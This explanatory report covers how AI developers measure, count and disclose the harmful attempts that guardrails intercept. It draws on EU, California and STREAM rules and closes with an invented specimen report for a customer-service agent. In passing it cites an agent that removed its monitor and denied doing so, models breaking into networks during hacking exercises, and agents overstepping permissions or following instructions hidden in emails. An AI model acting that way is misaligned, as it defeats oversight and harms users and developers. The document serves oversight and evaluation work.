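For internal use, the relevant configuration is the one staff use, which may have fewer guardrails than the public product. If a company gives its engineers a model with no filters, the public product's delivered rate doesn't apply to them.

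A decision to release weights depends on the helpful-only model, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights later or make anyone keep the guardrails. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask how much risk the release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. In 2024 they considered the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and substantial for nonconsensual sexual images. Their judgment about vulnerabilities predates models that can break into a hardened network unaided, so a developer would have to reassess that risk.

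The table lists the most informative configuration for each decision, along with other evidence that could change the answer:

| Decision | Most informative configuration | Other evidence that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model to the public through an app or API | Wrapped system, under attacks that adapt to it | The helpful-only model's abilities, which show how bad a failure could be, and the bare model's attempt rate |
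| Release the weights | Helpful-only model | The added risk compared with models and tools that are already available |
| Let staff use a model inside the company | The model with the permissions and guardrails that staff really have | Attempts found by monitoring, including any change to the monitor itself |
| Buy a product | Wrapped system, with the buyer's own settings and typical tasks | False positives, what each guardrail intercepted, and notice of later changes |
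| Compare training methods | Bare models, with the same system prompt and the same test cases | Refusals of harmless requests, and results under attack |

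## Who should be told about intercepted attempts, and what do the rules require?

A company buying an AI product can work with the total number of attempts the model made and the number each guardrail caught. A regulator deciding whether a release is acceptable may need to read the attempts themselves. Most objections to disclosure apply only to publishing everything. Developers can disclose less, for example by publishing aggregate figures, waiting before publishing, removing sensitive passages, or giving the full record only to a regulator or auditor.

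### Would the details help attackers?

An attacker facing several guardrails benefits from knowing which one stopped a request. Suppose a developer published that its input filter had missed 40 requests disguised as homework and that its output filter had caught the answers. Attackers would learn how to get past the input filter and could concentrate on the output filter. The text of an intercepted answer can also be dangerous, for example if it contains a working recipe.

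Totals reveal much less to attackers. In many live products, attackers can already tell when a guardrail has fired, so learning that the output filter caught 38 of 40 attempts adds little. The risk grows as the developer divides the total into smaller groups. For example, a table of miss rates by language and type of disguise would show attackers the weakest combination.

Delaying publication helps if the developer can fix the weakness in the meantime. The European Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for AI developers, lets a developer delay publication of outside testers' findings for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk. Delay does not solve the problem of publishing a recipe, which would still be dangerous afterwards.

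A report can redact sensitive details and still show readers what a test involved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes an example of a redacted test question and answer. The example leaves out the pathogen, the genetic target and about 600 words of laboratory steps, but readers can still see what the question required, how long the answer was, and that the question was of about average difficulty.

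If a redacted version would still reveal too much, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. Bowen and colleagues propose that the institute write the public summary itself. Both approaches let someone outside the company see the evidence without exposing it to attackers.

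### Would people misread the counts?

A developer that reports 5,000 interceptions in a million test cases has a lower interception rate (0.5%) than one that reports 50 in a thousand (5%), even though its count looks worse. False positives also distort the count.

Delaying a report doesn't solve this problem, and redacting it can make the problem worse by removing context. A follow-up letter from US Rep. Casar's office (2026) shows what context readers may lack. After Anthropic disclosed the break-ins during its hacking exercises, Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the company's search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it had found by then were the only ones.

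This problem is smaller in confidential reports because the recipient can ask questions. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its evidence included answers to more than two dozen questions about specific passages (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Ordinary readers cannot ask such questions, so a published count has to come with the number of cases and a definition of an attempt.

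Withholding the count does not prevent misreading either, as the identical clean results of systems A and B showed.

### Would the most thorough developers look the worst?

A developer that searches hard for attempts will find more of them, and publishing them may make it look more dangerous than a competitor that never searched. For example, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed that the company had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had become more concerned about misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), then listed the disclosure as an incident or hazard, which would not have happened if the company had published nothing.

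The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) was based on the same report. For eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those chats. The 133 million figure measures unfiltered traffic, not harm. If one chat in a million contained a serious attempt, about 133 attempts would have gone unfiltered, but readers can't make that estimate without knowing the real rate. Without it, the headline number can make a candid developer look much better or much worse than it should.

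An early version of the EU's code would have required a developer's report to regulators to match the one it used for its internal decisions. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dropped that requirement, partly out of concern that it might discourage research by leading company lawyers to demand strict approval before staff could study serious risks.

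Candour can also improve a developer's reputation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August report, calls it "a moderately positive update overall", although Mowshowitz admits to having been sceptical of such reports at first. The judgment assumes that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst. It also comes from a commentator willing to read a 186-page risk report, so it is weak evidence of how the press or customers will react.

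Publishing only aggregate figures does not help a thorough developer, because the total is what looks bad. Delaying publication only postpones the bad headlines. Reporting confidentially to a regulator avoids them, though the developer may still fear the regulator's response. To reduce that fear, the EU's code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A rule that applied to every developer would do more, since no developer could look better by staying silent. But it would have to require testing as well as disclosure, because developers who only had to report what they found could comply most easily by testing less. The EU's code addresses this by committing developers to state-of-the-art evaluations and, in most cases, to tests by outside evaluators.

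Leaving disclosure to each company has its own risks. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

### Would the records expose users?

Attempts recorded in an evaluation rarely involve users, because testers usually write the prompts. Privacy becomes a problem when a developer counts attempts in ordinary use, where a blocked answer might include a patient's history or a company's source code. Reporting only totals avoids nearly all of this problem, but a very small total can still identify someone, for example if a developer reports one blocked attempt to change a named customer's payroll.

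Redaction also works for individual cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) uses code names for real people and groups who misused Claude. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, so some were several months old when the report came out. The delay may have helped investigators, but it does not make private conversations less private. Code names also protect innocent users less reliably, because their files may contain details that colleagues would recognise.

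A confidential report sends the data to one more organisation. The EU's code therefore lets developers remove information from incident reports where other EU law requires it, and suggests privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor a released model. It also commits developers to keeping information about serious incidents for at least five years, whereas Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. A developer could delete the conversation and keep a short record of which guardrail blocked the action, what kind of action it was and whether it was harmful.

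### Does disclosure cost too much?

Recording interceptions takes little work because the guardrail already selects what to block, and a developer that stores the responses can count them later, as Zhang and colleagues did. Most of the effort goes into determining which blocks stopped something harmful.

A developer can estimate the share of blocks that were false positives without checking every block. If reviewers examine a random sample of 400, their estimate will be within about 5 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time, even if there were millions of blocks. Finding rare and serious attempts requires a larger sample or a targeted search.

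Comparing the wrapped system with the bare model requires running the tests twice. It also carries a security risk. Bowen and colleagues note that a company that builds a helpful-only model just to report on it has created something worth stealing, and they propose restricting access to that model. Counting interceptions avoids this risk because it requires only the wrapped system's records.

McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard to add little work to a rigorous evaluation. When they wrote sample answers, they found that many requirements needed only a few sentences. The EU's code adjusts the level of detail to the risk and lets smaller companies report less. Its chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to the obligations it covers.

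Of the four ways to limit disclosure, redaction probably takes the most work, because someone has to read every passage. Confidential reports shift some of the work to the regulator, and they achieve little if nobody there has time to read them. The chairs supported a proposal to expand the European Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that the Commission would need to recruit many more technical experts.

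### What Anthropic's redactions leave out

Anthropic removes some text from the public versions of its risk reports. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, Anthropic says it does this when the text might increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

A company could cite either ground to redact a guardrail's miss rate, since attackers could use the rate to estimate their chances of success and competitors could use it to judge how good the guardrail is. The commercial ground deserves more suspicion, because the company that benefits from the redaction also weighs its benefit to the public.

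Readers cannot always tell what is missing. In another risk report, Anthropic removed both the title and the text of one appendix, which the contents page lists only as "[Appendix redacted]". It falls between the appendices on the company's protection levels and the security of its model weights.

Some outsiders see text that is missing from the public reports. Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team everything it had redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also saw a version of the February 2026 report with five passages that the public version lacks. In its review, METR tried to point out which of its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see.

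METR's review is a real check because METR can object if the redacted text contradicts the public conclusions. But it works only if the reviewer is independent and the developer hands over everything relevant. If a developer never counted its intercepted attempts, there would be no count to redact, and the reviewer would have to know to ask for one.

### What the EU's code asks for

Independent experts wrote the EU's code to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates it to December 19, 2024, and the final version followed in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the law. The Commission's powers to enforce the law began on August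 2, 2026.

In the second draft, each developer was asked to compare a model's assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". The suggested target was to do this for 100% of the serious risks identified. Bowen and colleagues welcomed this because it was close to their own proposal.

The final chapter changes one side of the earlier comparison, so developers now compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". Elicitation means using better prompts, extra tools or further training to bring out everything a model can do. Testers must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and should have access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations.

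In practice, this probably means comparing something close to a helpful-only model with the wrapped system. The comparison can show the combined effect of the mitigations, but not how much comes from safety training and how much from guardrails. The new wording is stricter about measuring ability but vaguer about which mitigations must be off, since a tester could try to bring out a model's abilities by jailbreaking it with some of them still on.

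Neither version calls for a count of intercepted attempts. The final chapter does commit developers to testing how well their mitigations work, including under attack. The more the decision to release a model depends on its mitigations, the more thorough this testing must be. A miss rate would be natural evidence of how well the mitigations work.

Developers also have to give the Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If these include the model's original outputs rather than the filter's replacements, they might reveal attempts. The chance of seeing at least one in five samples is:

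1 − (1 − a)^5

With an attempt rate of 20%, like system B's, the chance is about 67%. At 1%, it is only about 5%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it would need a reason to suspect there was something to find.

The regulator, the AI Office, receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. Developers can redact this report only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary with high-level results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Developers can remove anything from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore report its attempt rates to the AI Office without publishing them.

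### When a blocked attempt counts as a near miss

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Serious incidents include major cybersecurity breaches, deaths and serious damage to health or property. An agent's attempt to break into a hospital's network would probably count as a near miss if a permission check stopped it, but Fable 5.1's blocked attempt to post a code review without the user's order would not.

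| Event | What the code commits developers to do |
|---|---|
| Attempt intercepted in a sealed test | Include the evaluation's results in the report to the AI Office, with no separate count of interceptions |
| Minor attempt intercepted in ordinary use | Nothing specific, though it may form part of general monitoring |
| Near miss | Take it into account when identifying risks, and update the report if it seriously undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable |
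| Serious incident | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

When developers report a serious incident, they also have to include any patterns that are reasonably likely to be connected with it, such as data on earlier near misses. The first report does not have to contain this information, so it may arrive weeks later. If no serious incident happens, a developer may never have to send the AI Office a separate report about a long series of near misses.

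The distinction between a sealed test and ordinary use depends on the seal, which was missing in Anthropic's hacking exercises.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition of an incident that includes near misses. It notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The uses it lists for incident reports include judging whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance.

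A regulator that receives reports only of actual harm learns something about the attempts that got through but not how many were made in total, so it cannot calculate a miss rate. Ten harmful events could mean that a guardrail missed ten attempts out of twenty or ten out of a million.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds, three of which require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

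A blocked answer about weapons would not fit any of these categories, but an agent's attempt to get around its monitor might, even if nobody was hurt. The case of the OpenAI agent that removed its monitor and then denied it comes close to fitting, because the agent was doing routine work rather than taking a test. But it is debatable whether the agent removed the monitor by deception and whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe. It is also unclear whether the law would apply if a guardrail had stopped the agent in time.

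SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can redact these to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose. These descriptions make it harder to hide what a missing passage was about. Developers must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

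New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. Faster reporting helps officials respond, but it does not by itself show how many attempts a guardrail stopped.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could examine a developer's records of intercepted attempts without making them public, which would address most of the concerns about helping attackers and attracting bad headlines. How useful this is depends on whether the audits cover those records or only check that the developer followed its own written procedures.

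The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It also reported that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Those standards would be an obvious place to require a count of intercepted attempts.

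### What STREAM requires

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is more specific than the EU's code about reporting which safeguards were on. It lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, and its development included consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and one point for meeting it in full.

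Three of the criteria concern the configuration:

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name the versions tested, identify any that match the released model, and state whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the released model was not tested, estimate how its abilities differ |
| Active mitigations | List those active in each evaluation, and state whether testers tried to get past them or used a model with fewer safeguards | Describe how hard the testers tried, or explain why they did not, and disclose how far refusals affected the results |
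| Other test conditions | Give results under major variations, such as different levels of safeguards, or state that there were none | Give summary statistics, or explain why there were no such tests |

Mitigations here include safety training, content classifiers and "unlearning" (training a model to lose dangerous knowledge). McCaslin and colleagues explain that a mitigation can suppress a behaviour during a test, leading evaluators to underestimate what the model could do for a determined attacker. For example, a model may seem to know nothing about biological weapons after unlearning, but an attacker may be able to recover the knowledge.

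Under these criteria, reporting a biology score for Fable 5 without mentioning the classifiers would not meet the minimum. Mentioning them would at least let readers know that a low score might come from a guardrail rather than a lack of ability.

The standard does not require developers to separate the guardrails' blocks from the model's refusals. It treats refusals mainly as an obstacle to measuring ability, and which component refused hardly matters for that purpose. A developer could report that 60 of 100 questions "resulted in refusals" and earn full credit, even if a classifier had stopped all 60. To learn how often the model attempted to answer, readers would need separate counts of blocks and refusals, along with the number of answers the model had already begun when the classifier stopped them.

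STREAM also measures only how well a test is reported, so a developer can earn full credit for clearly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

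## How should intercepted attempts be counted and reported?

To report intercepted attempts, an evaluator has to run the same cases with and without guardrails, record which component stopped each attempt, and check whether the blocks were right. Several official guides cover parts of this work, but most are about other kinds of tests.

### What official guidance covers

The closest match is the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out five steps for developers: stating what the safeguards must prevent, listing the safeguards, gathering evidence that they work, planning regular retests, and then deciding whether the evidence is good enough. The evidence can come from attacks on all the safeguards together or on individual components, and the institute recommends that third parties gather or assess some of it. The steps do not include counting the attempts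 each component stopped, but a developer who tested the components individually would already have much of the data.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detail on record-keeping. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. The guide advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and keep full logs of both the model's work and the grader's. However, it mainly covers tests of ability and excludes safeguard testing, AI agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also defines a refusal as a model declining a task "due to safeguards", which does not separate the model's own refusals from a guardrail's blocks.

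The network's guide builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. The network was still citing the draft in July.

Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers what developers publish about their models. It limits "model" to the network's structure and trained parameters, which leaves out guardrail classifiers. Amironesei and Dunietz leave the documentation of whole systems to future work because, they say, the methods are less mature. Their template therefore has a place to describe refusal training but no standard place for filters, although a developer could add one. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, covers whole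 systems, but it is a method for designing custom assessments, so each organisation would have to decide whether to count interceptions.

MLCommons, which runs public AI benchmarks, already lists bare models separately from systems with added guardrails. In one set of results from its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large with output moderation received "Very Good", while two smaller bare models, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini, received "Good". Mistral Large has no bare-model grade there, so readers can't tell how much the moderation contributed. MLCommons advises users to "consider the grade for the configuration you employ". The current safety benchmark, version 1.0, covers only single questions and answers, so it can't measure what an agent attempts.

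### Choosing the unit and the cases

The evaluator first has to decide what counts as one case. A case can be one request for a chatbot that answers single questions, but for an agent it is usually best to count the whole task as one case, because an agent can attempt the same thing many times.

Suppose an agent tries to make a forbidden payment, the permission check denies it four times, and the fifth try succeeds. The guardrail's miss rate is 20% if the evaluator counts tool calls, but 100% if the evaluator counts tasks, since this was the only task in which the agent made an attempt. The task count is the better headline figure because the payment went through despite the four denials. The evaluator should still log every tool call to keep a record of how the agent got through.

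The evaluator should write down what counts as an attempt before seeing any results, because they may be tempted to reclassify awkward cases afterwards. Besides dangerous cases, the test needs harmless ones to measure how often the guardrail blocks ordinary work.

Cases that engineers used to tune a guardrail don't belong in the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the same advice about prompts and settings, and calls using the same cases for tuning and testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A filter whose threshold was set on the test cases will probably have a higher miss rate on new ones.

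### Running the same cases in each configuration

The evaluator then runs every case on the bare model, with each guardrail alone, and with all the guardrails together in their normal order. The bare run gives the model's own attempt rate. The single-guardrail runs show what each one catches and what it blocks by mistake. The full run is necessary because the experiments on stacked defences showed that separate results do not reliably predict the combined one.

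If a provider's own filter stays on, the evaluator should describe the first run as the provider's system with no added guardrails.

Running each case several times helps separate the guardrail's effect from chance. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with output randomness switched off, 6.3% of responses still changed. They trace this to tiny arithmetic differences that arise when a computer processes prompts in different batches.

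A short trial run can catch logging mistakes. The evaluator can send each guardrail something it is certain to block and check that the log contains the guardrail's name, the time, and the model's original output. If the log keeps only the message that replaced the output, nobody can later check whether the block was right.

### Using shadow mode

Shadow mode is useful when a block would prevent the evaluator from seeing what happens next. With an input filter in shadow mode, the evaluator can see whether the model refuses the requests that the filter flagged. If two output filters run in sequence, putting the first in shadow mode lets the evaluator see whether the second catches the answers that the first would normally remove.

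On simple questions, one run in shadow mode can replace the bare run and all the single-guardrail runs if the guardrails only block. In shadow mode, the model behaves as if it had no guardrails, and the log contains every guardrail's verdict on every case. A guardrail that rewrites requests or answers has to run live, because its changes affect what happens next. A permission check on an agent also has to run live if the evaluator wants to know how the agent reacts to a denial. Shadow mode doesn't stop harmful actions, so agents tested in it need a sealed environment with no real accounts or payments.

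Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a similar approach to account bans. In their plan for a hypothetical developer, testers try to get harmful answers from a protected assistant. When the developer would have banned a tester, it instead tells them so and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.

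Suppose a tester needs 10 hours to get a harmful answer and would have been banned twice on the way. If replacing an account takes six hours, the developer adds 12 hours for the two bans and records 22 hours of effort. Enforcing the bans would have left the tester less time to look for weaknesses and made the results more erratic. The added time still gives testers a reason to avoid bans, as a real attacker would. But the total is only as reliable as the six-hour estimate. Some ways of getting an account are illegal to test, so Clymer and colleagues would rely on expert judgement for those.

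### Labelling each case

Every case in a run needs one main label. With N for all cases, K for those with an attempt and J for those in which an attempt got through, the labels fit the formula as follows:

| What happened | Where it counts |
|---|---|
| A filter blocked the request before the model read it | N only |
| The model refused or did the task safely | N only |
| The model made an attempt and a guardrail stopped it | N and K |
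| The model made an attempt and it got through | N, K and J |
| A guardrail blocked something harmless | N, and the separate count of false positives |
| Nobody could decide | N, with a range for K and J |

If a task fits several rows, the evaluator can label it with the most harmful outcome and log the others. For each block, the label should also name the guardrail responsible. Matching the guardrail's fixed message exactly, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids confusing a block with the model's own refusal.

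### Why the number of blocks is a poor measure of the model

Without labelling, the number of blocks combines harmful answers with harmless ones blocked by mistake. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the model complies with 20 of those. An output filter catches 19 of the 20 harmful answers. It also blocks 0.5% of the answers to the 9,900 harmless requests, which is about 50.

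The filter therefore made about 69 blocks, of which only 19 (28%) were real interceptions. Counting all 69 as attempts would make the model appear to have misbehaved more than three times as often as it did.

The total also responds weakly to changes in the model. If better training halved the attempts from 20 to 10, the number of blocks would fall only from about 69 to 59. If the developer instead adjusted the filter so that it blocked just 0.1% of harmless answers, the number would fall to about 29 with no change in the model.

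Reviewers can correct the count of interceptions by reading the blocked attempts. They can read all of them if there are 69, or a random sample if there are many more. They should not know which guardrail blocked an attempt or what an automatic grader decided, so that neither influences them.

The one harmful answer that got through is among the 9,931 unblocked responses, so reading the blocks will not find it, and a random sample of 400 unblocked responses would have about a 4% chance of including it. In a test, the evaluator knows which 100 requests were harmful and can grade every answer to them. Developers have no such list in ordinary use, so they can estimate the share of blocks that were correct much more easily than the miss rate.

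For the 100 harmful requests, the results would be:

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate, a | 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| Miss rate, m | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Delivered rate, d | 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions based on small counts. The miss rate is the least certain of the three because it depends on only 20 attempts. The interval for d should be calculated directly from the 1 in 100. Multiplying the upper ends for a and m would give about 7%, which is too high because both rates are unlikely to be at their upper ends at once.

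Reports need to give counts beside percentages, since the same 20 intercepted attempts can be 20% of the harmful requests but only 0.2% of all requests.

### When there was no attempt to observe

If an input filter blocks 150 of 200 dangerous questions and the model answers 5 of the other 50, the attempt rate for the wrapped system is 5 in 200, or 2.5%.

As with GPT-5.6-Sol in *BioDisclose*, the same test gives only a range for the bare model, from 2.5% (5 of 200) to 77.5% (155 of 200). A range that wide is almost useless, so the evaluator needs the bare run or shadow mode. If neither is possible, the evaluator should report the bare model's result as "unknown" and put the number of blocked requests beside it.

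### When an agent tries again after a block

What an agent does after a denial depends on that denial, so its later attempts are not independent of the first.

Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an agent makes ten attempts in each of ten tasks and the guardrail stops all 100, this assumption puts the miss rate at no more than about 3%. But if the ten attempts in each task were nearly identical, the evaluator effectively has only ten pieces of evidence, and the upper bound is about 26%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, and statisticians can estimate it with mixed models, which allow for results that come in groups. NIST used data from 22 language models to show that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

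A report can give two miss rates for the same tasks, one for the agent's first attempt in each task and one for all its attempts. If the second is much higher, the guardrail is vulnerable to repeated attempts. The evaluator should also report how many retries were safe alternatives.

### Partial answers and unreliable graders

Harmful answers are often incomplete. Clymer and colleagues suggest grading each one from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model would give. This keeps information that a yes-or-no label loses, but an average can mislead. Ten answers graded 0.1 have the same average as one graded 1 and nine graded 0, although the single complete answer may be far more dangerous. The evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing a threshold in advance, counting the answers above it, and publishing the distribution of grades.

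If a filter cuts off an answer midway, the evaluator should grade the part the user received separately from the part the filter held back. The evaluator should treat both parts as evidence about the model but count only the first as delivered output.

AI graders are also inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their grader identical requests twice, its verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed in 4.7% of the pairs. They therefore had it judge each answer five times and took the majority verdict. A human reviewer agreed with that verdict 79% of the time when the votes were unanimous, but only 56% of the time, no better than chance, when they were split. People should therefore read the answers with split votes and a sample of the rest.

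A grader may also decline to judge some answers. In the same experiment, the attack success rate for the undefended model was 66% if all such answers counted as harmless and 75% if they all counted as harmful. Publishing this range shows how much the result depends on the unjudged answers, which matters most when nobody has been able to decide whether they are harmful. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. The reviewer in this experiment relabelled 124 answers after an interval and gave the same label as before to 93% of them.

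### Guardrails that change before release

In the plan by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours as people discover new jailbreaks. No published test could match such a system exactly. They propose testing safeguards no stronger than the ones in use, so that the result is conservative, and continuing to attack the system after release.

An evaluator can also save the bare model's outputs and feed them to each new version of a filter. This avoids running the model again and immediately shows which attempts the new version would miss. It doesn't work if the model has changed too, and for an agent it tests only the actions before the filter's first changed verdict. In every case, the report should give the version and date of each guardrail, both as tested and as released.

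### One grave attempt and many trivial ones

An agent that attempts 200 unauthorised $5 refunds has a higher attempt rate than one that tries once to send a company's whole customer database to a stranger, though most companies would worry more about the database.

Evaluators can define a few severity levels before the test and report a separate count for each. A single weighted score is less useful because it depends on how many small refunds someone decided were as bad as one leaked database. Tests usually include too few severe attempts to estimate a miss rate reliably. If a guardrail stops the only two severe attempts in a test, its true miss rate for such attempts could still be as high as 78%. A short description of each severe attempt, with dangerous details removed, is more informative than a percentage.

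### A specimen report

The specimen below includes a list of what the company withholds, with the reason for each item and who has seen it.

Tallowmere Desk is an agent that reads customers' emails, issues refunds and edits account details. Its input filter checks each email before the model reads it, and its permission check can deny a tool call. The company, the product and all the figures are invented.

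#### Invented example: intercepted attempts in Tallowmere Desk 2.4

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Model 2.4.1, standard system prompt, input filter version 7, permission check version 12 |
| Test dates | March 2 to 6, in a sealed copy of the customer database |
| Unit | One whole task |
| Cases | 1,000 risky tasks, each inviting a breach of company policy, and 2,000 ordinary tasks |
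| Definition of an attempt | A tool call that the written refund or privacy policy forbids, whether or not it takes effect |

Results for the 1,000 risky tasks:

| Run | Requests blocked | Tasks with an attempt | All attempts stopped | An attempt got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model, guardrails in shadow mode | 0 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Input filter alone | 300 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Permission check alone | 0 | 184 | 161 | 23 |
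| Both guardrails | 300 | 92 | 80 | 12 |

Rates, with both guardrails active unless stated:

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate, bare model | 180 of 1,000 | 18.0% | 15.7% to 20.5% |
| Attempt rate, a | 92 of 1,000 | 9.2% | 7.6% to 11.2% |
| Miss rate, m | 12 of 92 | 13.0% | 7.6% to 21.4% |
| Delivered rate, d | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly blocked | 34 of 2,000 | 1.7% | 1.2% to 2.4% |

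Severity, with each task classed by its most serious attempt:

| Severity | Tasks with an attempt | All attempts stopped | An attempt got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: a refund over the limit that staff can reverse | 70 | 59 | 11 |
| Serious: one customer's data exposed or money lost | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Grave: many customers' data exposed or money lost | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Notes on the counts:

| Subject | Note |
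|---|---|
| Blocked requests | The input filter would have blocked 300 tasks in the shadow run. The model made an attempt in 86 of them. |
| Grave attempts | In both, the agent followed an instruction hidden in an email to export the customer list. |
| Retries | The permission check stopped the first attempt in 84 of 92 tasks, a first-attempt miss rate of 8.7%. The agent tried again in 21 of the 84 and got through in 4. |
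| Checks by hand | Two reviewers read all 93 tasks in which the permission check denied something. In 9, the denied action was harmless. |
| Possible undercount | The reviewers also read 150 of the 599 tasks with no denial and no recorded attempt. They found no attempts, but up to about 12 could remain in the 599. If so, the miss rate would be about 23%. |
| Grader | The AI grader declined to judge 5 tasks. The reviewers found attempts in 3, which the total of 92 includes. |
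| Change before release | On March 12, the company loosened the input filter and reran the 300 blocked tasks. The new version blocked 281. The model made an attempt in 4 of the other 19, and the permission check stopped all 4. The company has not remeasured false positives. |

Information withheld:

| Item | Reason | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the 12 tasks in which an attempt got through | Attackers could reuse it. The company will publish edited versions once it has fixed the weaknesses. | Outside auditor |
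| Miss rates for each type of disguise | They would show attackers which disguise works best. | Outside auditor |
| The permission check's exact rules | Attackers could plan around them, and competitors could copy them. | Outside auditor, who agreed that the security reason was sufficient |
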